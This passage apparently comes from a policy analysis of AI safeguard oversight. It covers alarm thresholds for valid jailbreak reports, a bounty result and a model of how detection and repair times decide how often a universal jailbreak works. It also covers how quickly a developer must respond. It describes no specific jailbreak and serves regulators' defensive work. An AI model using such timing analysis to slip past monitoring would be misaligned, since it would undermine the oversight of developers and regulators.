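The regulator should set an alarm level in advance, because monthly counts of valid reports vary by chance. If a service averages one valid report a month, it will get three or more in about 8% of months even if its safeguards haven't changed, so an alarm level of three would cause a false alarm most years. It will get four or more in only 2% of months, so four is a reasonable alarm level for this service.

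A low count of valid jailbreak reports is reassuring only if many people are looking and can easily report what they find. In Anthropic's first bounty for its filters, reported in 2025, 183 active participants filed 113 reports in about two months, and none was valid. That result is somewhat reassuring given the number of participants, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 valid reports a month.

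#### Time to detect and time to fix

The average number of working jailbreaks equals the rate at which new ones appear multiplied by the average time each one lasts. Suppose attackers find an average of 1.5 universal jailbreaks every 30 days, and the developer takes 10 days to detect each one and 2 more to fix it. On average, 1.5/30 × 12 = 0.6 jailbreaks work at any given time. If they appear independently, at least one works 1 − e^(−0.6), or 45%, of the time.

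Halving the detection time to 5 days lowers this share to 30%, while halving the repair time lowers it only to 42%. A developer that advertises repairs within a day may therefore be working on the smaller part of the problem. The calculation leaves out jailbreaks that nobody detects, so the true share is higher.

Detection time is hard to measure because the developer rarely knows when an attacker first used a technique. Once the developer learns of a technique, it can search its stored conversations for earlier uses. The regulator could also have a team use a new jailbreak on the live service without warning the developer and record how long the developer takes to notice.

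The Fable 5 case gives one published indication of repair time. Anthropic had a new classifier ready when the government lifted its controls on 30 June, 19 days after Amazon's call to officials. The repair may have taken much less time. Outside users had no access to the model for most of those 19 days, so the figure is weak evidence of how long users would normally be exposed. The 24-hour patching cycle in the example safety case is an assumption about a hypothetical developer, not a measurement.

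#### How fast is fast enough

The acceptable response time depends on how long an attacker needs to cause harm after getting past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues simulate a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. With their example numbers, risk takes three months to exceed the tolerable level, because novices need time to complete their projects. A developer that strengthens its safeguards or restricts access within one month would act in time.

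Both periods are examples, and the authors call the one-month limit arbitrary. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't increase the number of attempts, which is optimistic if the jailbreak becomes widely known. For a cyberattack that takes two days, a one-month response would come far too late. The regulator would then have to require either a stronger safeguard at the start or the power to suspend access within hours.
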